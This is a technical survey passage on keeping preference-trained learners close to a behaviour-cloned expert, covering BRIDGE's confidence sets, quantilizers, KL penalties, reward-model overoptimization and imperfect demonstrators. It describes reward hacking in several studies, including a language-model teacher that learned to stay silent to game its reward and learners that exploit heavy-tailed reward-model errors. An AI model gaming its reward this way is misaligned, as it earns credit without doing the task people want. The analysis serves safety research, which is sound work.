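To lower the limit on harm from 7.8% of episodes to one in 1,000, the radius must shrink from 0.1 to about 0.011. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so this takes about 80 times as many demonstrations. In a world the size of the BRIDGE paper's Gridworld, even with known dynamics and only 90% confidence, the guarantee requires tens of thousands of demonstrations for a radius of 0.1 and more than 2 million for 0.011. There is still up to a 10% chance that the expert is outside the set, and if so, the limit on harm doesn't apply.

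The clone also can't learn from recordings how to handle an emergency that never occurs in them, and a 95% chance of including a one-in-1,000 emergency at least once requires about 3,000 demonstrations. The clone may therefore be dangerous in an emergency, even though the supposedly safe set is centred on it. The cloned policy in the Ant task has this kind of rare failure.

Ordinary comparisons are unlikely to reveal the problem early, because most pairs of attempts won't include the emergency either. A query about simulated behaviour could show a person the agent's response before a real emergency happens, if the simulator includes that kind of emergency.

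### Distances calculated from recordings

The limits above use the true distance between policies, but BRIDGE calculates distances under dynamics estimated from the demonstrations. Suppose a trolley blocks a delivery robot's corridor in 5% of episodes, and the clone stops for it. There is a 36% chance that none of 20 demonstrations includes a trolley. Trolleys would then have probability 0 under the estimated dynamics. A policy that drives into trolleys but otherwise copies the clone would have an estimated distance of 0, so no radius would exclude it. Its true distance is 0.22, and it causes a collision in 5% of episodes.

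The theorem allows for errors in the dynamics by making the radius large enough to keep the expert in the set. The larger radius also lets in more policies that might be unsafe. A safety guarantee would instead need to exclude any policy that could be too far from the expert under the true dynamics.

BRIDGE updates its estimate of the dynamics as it learns, but it builds the confidence set only once, before the first query. As the algorithm is written, it doesn't recalculate which policies belong in the set if it encounters a trolley later.

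### What BRIDGE's experiments measured

Macuglia and colleagues say their experiments show that BRIDGE corrects the clone's blind spots with "far fewer risky interactions than pure online RL", but neither the main text nor the experimental appendix reports how many trials were harmful. The regret curves measure the learner's current estimate of the best policy, so a learner could fail in half its trials and still show low regret.

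The researchers could have counted harmful trials in at least two of their tasks, since Gridworld has a penalty area and the Ant robot can flip over. Counting flips or visits to the penalty area for both BRIDGE and the online baseline would test the safety claim directly.

The limit on harm doesn't apply to the robot experiments, even in theory, because the researchers filtered policies by their average embeddings instead of the Hellinger distance. Each average also required 200 runs, so outside a simulator, a dangerous candidate policy could have caused harm up to 200 times before the filter rejected it.

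The argument that BRIDGE explores safely is therefore theoretical, and it gives useful limits only when the radius is very small.

### When the learner outruns its reward model

There is better evidence that moving far from the clone makes a reward model unreliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human labels would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimised a policy against a smaller model and scored its answers with the gold model.

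The policy started as a clone of human-written answers, so the experiment shows what happens as a learner moves away from its demonstrations. In one version, called best-of-n sampling, the clone writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the clone, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. At 25 nats, the score is back to that of the clone. The smaller model's own score keeps rising in the meantime, so the developer gets no warning.

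Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve that also rose and fell. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the clone, and it affected that score much as stopping training early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

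The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results well. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem.

### How far more comparisons let a learner go

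With more comparisons, a learner should be able to move further before the reward model misleads it. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that, but they had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

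$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once the distance K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further brings little or no benefit and risks selecting answers that the reward model overrates. To double the useful distance, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. In the theoretical model, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%, assuming every answer that people compared is relevant to the new prompt.

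Aouad and colleagues tested this range with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. Under either formula, each additional comparison helps less than the one before.

The experiments didn't use human labels. The researchers also found the best stopping point for each reward model by checking the gold score, which a developer wouldn't have. A developer could use the formula to estimate a distance in advance, but the formula depends on how much the answers to different prompts overlap, which is hard to measure. The theory also assumes that someone chose the pairs before seeing any answers. It doesn't cover how much further a learner could go with new comparisons of its own behaviour,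 which the Atari system used to limit reward hacking.

### Limiting how much more likely anything becomes

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's "quantilizer" chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction of actions a trusted policy might take, instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

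Suppose a clone proposes many possible trajectories and the quantilizer picks one at random from the 10% with the highest predicted reward. Each trajectory in that 10% becomes 10 times as likely as it was under the clone. If the clone causes harm in 0.1% of episodes, the quantilizer therefore causes harm in at most 1%, even if the reward model gives harmful trajectories the highest scores. Likewise, if the clone causes 5 dollars of damage per episode on average, the quantilizer causes at most 50 dollars on average.

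The following calculation compares this cap with other limits. Each one is just loose enough to allow the quantilizer in the example. The clone causes harm in 0.1% of episodes.

| Limit on distance from the clone | Setting | Harmful episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectory more than 10 times as likely | 10 | 1% |
| χ² divergence | 9 | 9.6% |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 43% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.83 | 92% |

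The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average squared proportional change in each trajectory's probability, so it heavily penalises making a rare event common. BRIDGE would normally use a much smaller radius than 0.83, but a radius that small would exclude the quantilizer along with the harmful policies. Macuglia and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance because it makes their analysis tractable and is convenient to compute, but it isn't particularly good at separating useful changes from dangerous ones.

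The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe its starting policy is. If the clone causes harm in 10% of episodes, choosing from the top 10% could mean harm every time. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing from a larger fraction, but the policy will then improve less. The cap must also apply to complete trajectories, because choosing from the top 10% separately at each of 50 steps could make a trajectory up to 10⁵⁰ times as likely as it was under the clone. A language model can write many complete answers before anyone uses one, but a robot would have to predict its trajectories, and the predictions might be wrong.

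### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no benefit when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They treat the predicted reward as the true value plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if its probability falls only slowly as its size grows.

Suppose the reward model overrates one in a billion of the clone's answers by at least 1,000 points. A learner that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points of predicted reward, with a KL divergence from the clone of only 0.15. If one answer in 10¹⁵ is overrated by 100,000 points, the learner can make the same gain by giving such answers 0.01% of the time, with a divergence of 0.0024. The learner can therefore gain predicted reward even as its divergence approaches zero, without giving better answers than the clone. If the errors followed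 a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving answers overrated by 1,000 points 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

In this example, the learner still behaves almost exactly like the clone. Its policy would usually be useless rather than dangerous, unless the overrated behaviour is so harmful that even 0.01% of the time is too often.

Kwa and colleagues also found evidence that the problem may not affect current reward models. The scores of the two open models they tested were probably light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare quickly. An automated search for high-scoring text found an answer so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, yet this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search couldn't cover every possible answer, so extreme errors may still exist.

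A designer can also prevent infinite gains by limiting the reward. This may introduce a new error, since a trading program would then receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for a large one. Even light-tailed errors can mislead the learner if they depend on the true quality. Kwa and colleagues think such errors explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes a different objection, that a learner can stay close to a clone of the expert without staying close to the expert. Suppose an expert driver never runs a red light, the clone does so 1% of the time, and the learner copies the clone exactly. The learner's KL divergence from the clone is 0, but its divergence from the expert is infinite. The Hellinger distance avoids this problem, because the distance from learner to expert can't exceed the sum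 of their distances from the clone. In this example, the Hellinger distance from learner to expert is only 0.07.

Their main theorem concerns how an ideal imitator handles situations that no recording includes. The imitator assigns some weight to every possible explanation of the expert's behaviour, and more to simpler ones. One explanation is that the expert will behave as usual until the first fire alarm and then do whatever maximises the reward. Recordings without a fire alarm can't rule this out. If this explanation takes 30 more bits to describe than the usual one, it gets about a billionth as much weight. A learner can then switch to maximising reward after an alarm, which adds about 21 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, however many recordings without alarms there are.

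Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with a language model that played a teacher. The learner's reward was how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Its total KL divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation was limited to 10 nats in one version and 20 in another. Training led the learner to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the learner's KL divergence came from starting this pattern, and continuing it added little. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

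A budget of 10 nats can make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent in this way, so the learner had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitated it. The experiment used three runs at each budget, after the researchers discarded one 10-nat run that hadn't learned to get much reward. The learner exploited an imitator's simple mistakes, but its silence wasn't a response to a new situation such as a fire alarm.

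They don't conclude that designers should replace KL with a distance that has a maximum value. They prove that if the limit uses total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities two policies give the same event), the learner makes only reward-maximising actions more likely, even when it starts from the expert's policy. This matters if maximising the reward is dangerous. A Hellinger limit has a similar weakness. A limit of 0.2 around a perfectly safe expert still allows harm in 7.8% of episodes. A KL limit around the expert rules out anything the expert never does.

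Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. It would keep every plausible model of the expert and give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three models put the probability of "drive on" at 90%, 80% and 20%, and the only other action is "stop", the imitator drives on 20% of the time, stops 10% of the time and asks for help the other 70%. As long as one of the models is correct, a KL limit around this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit around the expert.

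The exact method is impossible to compute, and nobody has tested a practical version as a base for reinforcement learning. It also needs an expert on call, though in theory requests for help become rare over time. The fire-alarm theorem also assumes an ideal clone that considers every possible explanation, which real clones don't do.

### Limiting where the learner goes

A penalty that compares actions one at a time can miss their consequences. A car that takes one wrong turn may copy the expert's steering for the rest of the journey and still end up on the wrong road. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, instead penalises changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

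The researchers assume that the predicted and true rewards have a correlation of r over the starting policy's behaviour. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, their penalty grows stronger as this correlation falls. One can derive the guarantee by splitting the predicted reward into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated error. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

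$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{predicted gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is now the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8, a predicted gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the learner has to move to a χ² of 4 for the same predicted gain, the lower limit becomes −0.25, so the change might make things worse.

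In every environment Laidlaw and colleagues tested, penalising changes in occupancy led to higher true rewards than penalising changes in actions. In some environments, it was hard to find an action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement.

But a high correlation doesn't show that the reward model detects rare disasters. Suppose the model is perfect except that it misses an accident that happens at one step in 1,000 and lowers the true reward by 10 standard deviations. Its correlation with the true reward is still about 0.95. The guarantee also covers only average reward, which can improve even if accidents become more common. The penalty doesn't make early trials safe either, because it relies on occupancy estimates from states the learner has already visited.

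A stricter option is to ban unfamiliar actions. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to combinations of states and actions that the recordings don't support, and their method excludes these from the learner's choices. They report that it learned efficiently on robot-control data. The ban should prevent harm that requires an action the expert never took in that situation, but it also excludes safe improvements that the expert never tried. The method still needs a rule for what to allow in states that aren't in the recordings.

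### Labelling safety separately

All these limits use distance as a substitute for safety. A designer could instead ask people directly whether an attempt was safe. Ordinary comparisons are a poor way to find out, because each answer combines safety with everything else the person cares about. If a reward model learns to subtract 5 points for a collision and add 1 for each second saved, it will score an attempt with a collision above a collision-free attempt that takes 6 seconds longer.

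*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that keeps judgements of performance and safety separate. People compare pairs of recorded clips by how well the learner performs, and label each clip safe or unsafe. The policy trains on the comparisons, much as in Contrastive Preference Learning, but it must also make safe clips more likely and unsafe ones less likely, relative to a reference policy. If it doesn't do this well enough, training gives more weight to the safety labels.

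An earlier approach, Safe RLHF, fits one model to the reward and another to the safety cost, then trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping the cost within a limit. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in the two models build up over long control tasks, so their method, PreSa, uses neither. They report that PreSa was at least as safe in simulated control tasks as methods with access to the true costs. In driving tasks with real human feedback, it completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than Safe RLHF.

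However, the safety requirement applies to the average over all clips, so a policy that has to classify clips correctly with an average probability of 95% could still be completely wrong about a type of accident that makes up 2% of them. PreSa also learns only from existing recordings, some of which must show unsafe behaviour for people to label. An expert who never has an accident can't provide such examples, so someone has to stage them, simulate them or collect them from past failures.

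## What happens when the expert is imperfect?

Keeping a learner near an expert reduces the number of preference queries because it excludes most other policies, including any that are better than the expert's. BRIDGE's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming the expert is optimal. Human experts have habits, get tired and may never have tried a better method. A limit tight enough to save many queries can therefore also stop the learner from doing better than the expert.

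### A faster route outside the radius

Suppose a delivery robot learns from an operator who always drives it down a long corridor, which takes 60 seconds. In 5% of episodes, a courtyard gate is open, and a shortcut through it takes 40 seconds. The clone copies the operator perfectly. A policy that differs from the clone only by taking the shortcut when the gate is open behaves differently in 5% of episodes, so its Hellinger distance from the clone is √0.05, or about 0.22. A radius of 0.2 around the clone excludes this faster policy.

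BRIDGE draws both attempts in every comparison from inside the radius, so nobody sees the robot use the shortcut. The robot loses an average of 1 second per delivery, whether it makes 10 queries or 10,000. BRIDGE may well learn from the answers that people value speed, but it still returns a policy from inside the radius.

There is a simple ceiling on what the robot can gain. Two deterministic policies behave identically until they disagree, so a policy within radius r of the clone can do better only in a fraction r² of episodes:

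$$s(\pi)-s(\pi^{\text{BC}})\;\le\;r^2\,G$$

G is the largest possible improvement in a single episode. With r at 0.2 and G at 20 seconds, the average gain is at most 0.8 seconds. If the gate were always open, the shortcut would save 20 seconds on every delivery, but the policy that uses it would be at distance 1. Randomised policies could take the shortcut slightly more often, in up to 7.8% of episodes, which is also the figure that limits harm at a distance of 0.2.

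More demonstrations from the same operator reduce the largest possible gain. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times as many would halve the radius to 0.1 and the largest possible gain would fall to 0.2 seconds.

### BRIDGE's tests of radius and data

Macuglia and colleagues varied BRIDGE's filter radius on the simulated Reacher arm, using 20 demonstrations. With a large radius, BRIDGE filtered out few candidates and performed much like the online baseline. Reducing the radius helped until the filter began to remove the best candidates, which caused regret that more queries could not eliminate.

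The researchers could see where this happened because they knew the true reward, which a user wouldn't know. A user could mistake the effect of a radius that is too small for success, because the list of candidates shrinks quickly and the learner settles on one of them.

More demonstrations also lowered regret on Reacher. BRIDGE quickly found the best policy in its candidate set each time, so regret probably fell mostly because a better clone gave it better candidates, not because it needed fewer queries to find the best one.

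In Gridworld, the researchers replaced some of the expert's recorded actions with random ones. They then measured the share of policies that stayed in the confidence set, averaged over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | Clean data | 10% of actions corrupted | 20% of actions corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
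| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With 10% of actions corrupted, increasing the number of demonstrations from 80 to 1,000 barely changed how many policies the filter removed. Macuglia and colleagues conclude that the filter still works on noisy data, but with 20% corruption and 1,000 demonstrations it removed fewer than 5% of policies. These figures measure only the size of the remaining set, not whether it still contained the best policy or how much regret the noise caused.

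### How did the researchers set the radius?

With 10 demonstrations, less than 0.01% of the random policies were kept in the main Gridworld experiment, compared with 99.9% in the test in the table. In the description of the method, the only condition for a policy to enter the set is that its distance is below R.

The smaller set is about the size that a tight radius would produce. A random policy has a one in five chance of matching the clone in any given square, and the shortest route across a 4 × 4 grid takes six moves, so about 32 of 500,000 random policies would match the clone in all six squares where it makes those moves.

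The larger sets are harder to explain. Every episode starts in the same corner, so 80% of random deterministic policies choose a different first action from a deterministic clone and are at distance 1 from it. A radius below 1 would keep at most about 20% of the policies, while a radius of 1 would keep them all. A mix of both kinds of run could average 58.5%, but the standard deviation would be at least 40 percentage points, not the 16.3 reported in the paper. The test probably used a randomised clone or a different sample of candidates.

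A randomised clone would also explain why more data stopped helping. If a fifth of the recorded actions are random draws from all five options, the expert's real choice appears 84% of the time. A clone that reproduces these frequencies perfectly is still at distance 0.76 from the clean expert over 10 steps:

$$\sqrt{1-0.84^{10/2}}\approx 0.76$$

With 10% corruption, the distance is 0.58. Extra demonstrations can't reduce either figure, because the clone accurately copies the noise. BRIDGE's theoretical radius doesn't account for this noise and shrinks as data accumulate, so it would eventually exclude the clean expert's policy. A radius wide enough to keep that policy would also let in many others.

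When the best policy is deterministic, a simple way to correct for this kind of noise is to copy the most frequent action in each state. If each recorded action has a 20% chance of being corrupted, the most frequent action after 20 visits to a state is almost certain to be the expert's. This works less well in rare states, which may appear only once or twice in the recordings.

### Slips, mistakes and different aims

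Random slips are only one way for an expert to be imperfect. An expert may also make the same mistake every time, or act well by standards that the person judging the attempts doesn't share. In the delivery example, these problems require different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Effect of more demonstrations | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The operator occasionally takes a wrong turn | The clone copies the slips at the operator's rate, but the operator's usual action becomes easier to identify | Copy the most frequent action, or model the error rate |
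| A consistent mistake | The operator never tries the shortcut | The clone repeats the mistake more reliably | Compare or rank attempts that include better behaviour, and allow the learner to move further away |
| Different aims | The operator drives fast, but the person judging wants care | The clone follows the operator's aims more closely | Use answers from the person whose aims should count, and let them outweigh the demonstrations |

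Recordings alone don't show whether the operator is making a consistent mistake or has different aims. One way to find out is to have the operator answer some of the comparison queries. An operator who had overlooked the shortcut would probably prefer it once they saw it, while one who avoids the courtyard for a reason would still choose the corridor.

### Modelling how competent the source is

Agnihotri and Jain allow for unreliable offline data by modelling the person who produced them. Their algorithm, PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), begins with a file of comparisons, rather than demonstrations. It describes the rater's competence with two numbers, β for how deliberately the rater answers and λ for how well the rater knows the true reward weights θ. The rater judges by an imperfect estimate of those weights:

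$$\vartheta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\theta,\tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}I\right),\qquad P(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\phi(\tau_0)-\phi(\tau_1))\cdot\vartheta\big)$$

If β is 0, the rater answers at random. If λ is 2, the rater's estimate of each weight is typically off by about 0.5.

Knowing β prevents overconfidence. Suppose the learner considers two explanations equally likely, one in which the first attempt is better by 1 point and one in which the second is. With β at 3, one answer changes the odds from even to 20 to 1. With β at 0.5, it changes them only to 1.6 to 1. PSPL uses the model as follows:

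1. Update the initial beliefs about the reward weights and the dynamics using the offline file.
2. Draw two complete models at random from the current beliefs, each with its own weights and dynamics.
3. Work out the best policy for each model, run both policies once, and ask the rater which trajectory is better.
4. Update the beliefs and return to step 2.
5. At the end, return the best policy under the most probable weights and dynamics.

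With PSPL, misleading offline data can make a good policy look unlikely, but they don't exclude it permanently the way BRIDGE's radius does. PSPL could therefore eventually try the courtyard, but it also has no protection against trying dangerous policies.

The guarantee concerns simple regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of the best one. Let δ₂ be the chance that a policy estimated from the offline file alone is more than ε below the best. After K online queries, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, the simple regret is at most

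$$\sqrt{\frac{SAH^2\left(3\varepsilon^2+10\,\delta_2\,SH\ln\frac{2KSA}{\delta_1}\right)}{2K+(2K-1)L}}$$

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and L is the natural logarithm of SAH/δ₁. Better offline data reduce δ₂ and ε, and more queries increase K. For a world with 16 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, where the total reward can't exceed 10, the formula gives these limits with 1,000 queries, ε at 0.5 and δ₁ at 0.05:

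| Chance that the offline estimate is poor | Limit on simple regret |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 |

The first limit is larger than the greatest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 1, while allowing a 1% chance of a poor estimate, would take about 120,000 queries. As with BRIDGE, the formula is more useful for understanding how offline data help than for predicting how many queries a project needs.

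Agnihotri and Jain report that offline data consistently improved online learning. They also found that telling the learner how competent the rater was reduced simple regret substantially further, with larger reductions for more competent raters. Their method, PSPL, outperformed existing methods in simulations and image generation.

In practice, somebody has to estimate the rater's competence. In Agnihotri and Jain's setup, the same rater also answers the online queries. If that rater has the wrong weights in mind, more answers only produce a more precise estimate of those wrong weights. The limit above still approaches zero as K grows, so it seems to require online answers that reflect the true weights. PSPL therefore handles careless answers well, but correcting a consistent misunderstanding takes a second, better-informed rater.

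### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A designer can also use imperfect demonstrations to infer what better behaviour would look like. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model that gives higher total scores to higher-ranked demonstrations, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as ordinary comparisons, and then trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, the policy often did better than the best demonstration.

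Suppose an operator records deliveries of 70, 60 and 50 seconds, and a person ranks the faster ones higher. A reward model trained on these rankings may score a 40-second delivery higher still, although no recording was that fast. Behavioural cloning would reproduce some mixture of the three recordings.

T-REX can correct a consistent mistake if the demonstrations vary enough to show the direction of improvement. It is also risky, because if no demonstration includes a collision caused by speed, the reward model may keep rewarding faster driving. Keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour-cloned policy would reduce that risk but also prevent most of the improvement that T-REX is designed to find.

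Ranking demonstrations takes human work too. In *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues work on generating comparisons automatically from suboptimal demonstrations and training a reward model on them. This saves annotators' time, but the reward model depends on whether the automatic procedure correctly identifies better behaviour.

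Cho, Ju and colleagues argue that methods that train a policy directly on comparisons have a related difficulty, because they often treat recorded behaviour as if an optimal policy had produced it. Their remedy, Policy-labeled Preference Learning, accounts for the policy behind each trajectory and models people's preferences by how far that policy falls short of an optimal one.

### Filtering unreliable answers

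The person answering the queries can also be unreliable. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that corrupting just 10% of answers can sharply reduce performance. Its method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so an answer is more likely to be wrong if the reward model gives it a very low probability.

RIME measures surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's answer. It leaves an answer out of training if the surprise exceeds

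$$-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta_t\,s$$

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers that RIME trusted at the last update, α is 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the surprise across answers. The multiplier β_t (unrelated to PSPL's β) falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter as the reward model improves. If ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, RIME at first drops answers that the model gave less than a 2.1% chance, and later those below 5.8%. If the model gave an answer less than a 0.1% chance, RIME trains on the opposite answer instead of dropping it.

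The filter needs a reasonably accurate reward model from the start, because early errors in the model would make the filter reject correct answers. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, the same bonus that guides the policy's initial exploration. On two simulated walking tasks with 30% of answers wrong, this pretraining reduced the drop in performance when training on human-style feedback began.

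Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six robot-arm and walking tasks, with ten runs of each. They report that it did significantly better than four existing preference methods when answers were noisy. A program supplied the answers and reversed each one with a fixed probability. Random errors like these suit a filter that looks for isolated contradictions.

People's mistakes often follow a pattern. The Atari annotators, for example, favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. If 70% of the answers about a type of play share a bias, the reward model will probably learn it, and RIME may then discard or reverse the 30% that were right. It could also discard or reverse a rare but correct answer about an emergency. RIME therefore helps with random annotator errors, and it does not correct errors in demonstrations.

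### When the demonstrator and the annotator disagree

A difference in aims is more awkward, because neither person has made an error. Suppose the operator's demonstrations lead the learner to believe, with odds of 19 to 1, that speed matters most. The person answering queries cares more about caution, and each answer doubles the odds in favour of caution on average. If the demonstrations only set the learner's initial beliefs, as in DemPref, about five answers are enough to make caution the more likely priority. If many demonstrations had raised the odds in favour of speed to a million to 1, it would take about 20.

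With a hard limit, even a million answers might not be enough, because the cautious policy may be outside the allowed set. A KL penalty falls in between, since the annotator's preference can prevail if the predicted gain is large enough. In systems that automatically rank demonstrations above the learner's attempts, every such label adds evidence for the operator's aims, even when the annotator would have preferred the attempt.

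RIME could make the disagreement harder to see. If the reward model had first learned from people who value speed, it might assign such a low probability to a cautious person's answers that RIME would reverse them.

Agnihotri and Jain suggest that λ can also represent how closely one user's preferences match those of the wider population. This works when individual differences cancel out across many people. But if a company pays all its operators per delivery, they will all tend to overvalue speed. Treating their differences from the true weights as independent errors would overstate how much evidence their agreement provides about those weights. Even when statistics can show that two groups want different things, the designer has to decide whose preferences the robot should follow.

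### When the expert's policy isn't the right target

Sometimes the expert behaves perfectly but the learner can't do the same. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that perfect imitation is often impossible, for instance because the expert has information the learner lacks. They explain that a better algorithm or more computation can't remove the resulting error, because no policy available to the learner matches the expert's.

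Suppose a driver slows down on the 10% of days when there is ice, but the robot has no sensor for ice. A clone that matches the driver's frequencies slows down on a random 10% of days. If accidents are serious enough, the robot would do better to drive slowly every day. That policy is at distance 0.83 from the clone, so most limits on that distance would exclude it, even though the demonstrations contain no mistakes. Comparisons can help because a person can judge which of the robot's possible behaviours works best, but only if the learner may try behaviour that far from the clone.

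Distance can also penalise differences that don't affect reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* argues that for many questions put to a language model, the aim is to earn a high reward rather than to reproduce the expert's distribution of answers. If an expert uses two correct proofs equally often and the learner always writes the first, both earn full reward, yet the distance between their distributions is 0.54. With ten equally common proofs, it would be 0.83.

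### Widening the limit during training

A learner could start close to the expert's behaviour and move further from it as the evidence improves. The Atari experiments came closest to testing this by gradually removing the training term that favours the expert's actions, and the results were mixed. The removal followed a schedule rather than responding to people's answers, so it couldn't adapt to the quality of the expert.

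If the highest-scoring policies are all close to the edge of the confidence set, the set may exclude better ones. The designer could then add a few policies from just outside the set to the comparisons.

Testing them could take many answers if the difference rarely appears. In the delivery example, suppose the person always prefers a 40-second delivery to a 60-second one and chooses at random when the times are equal. Since the gate is open in only 5% of episodes, the shortcut policy would win 52.5% of comparisons against the clone. Its lead would reach two standard errors after about 1,600 answers. If someone opened the gate for the test, a few comparisons would be enough. But the robot would still have to drive through the courtyard before anyone knew whether it could do so safely.
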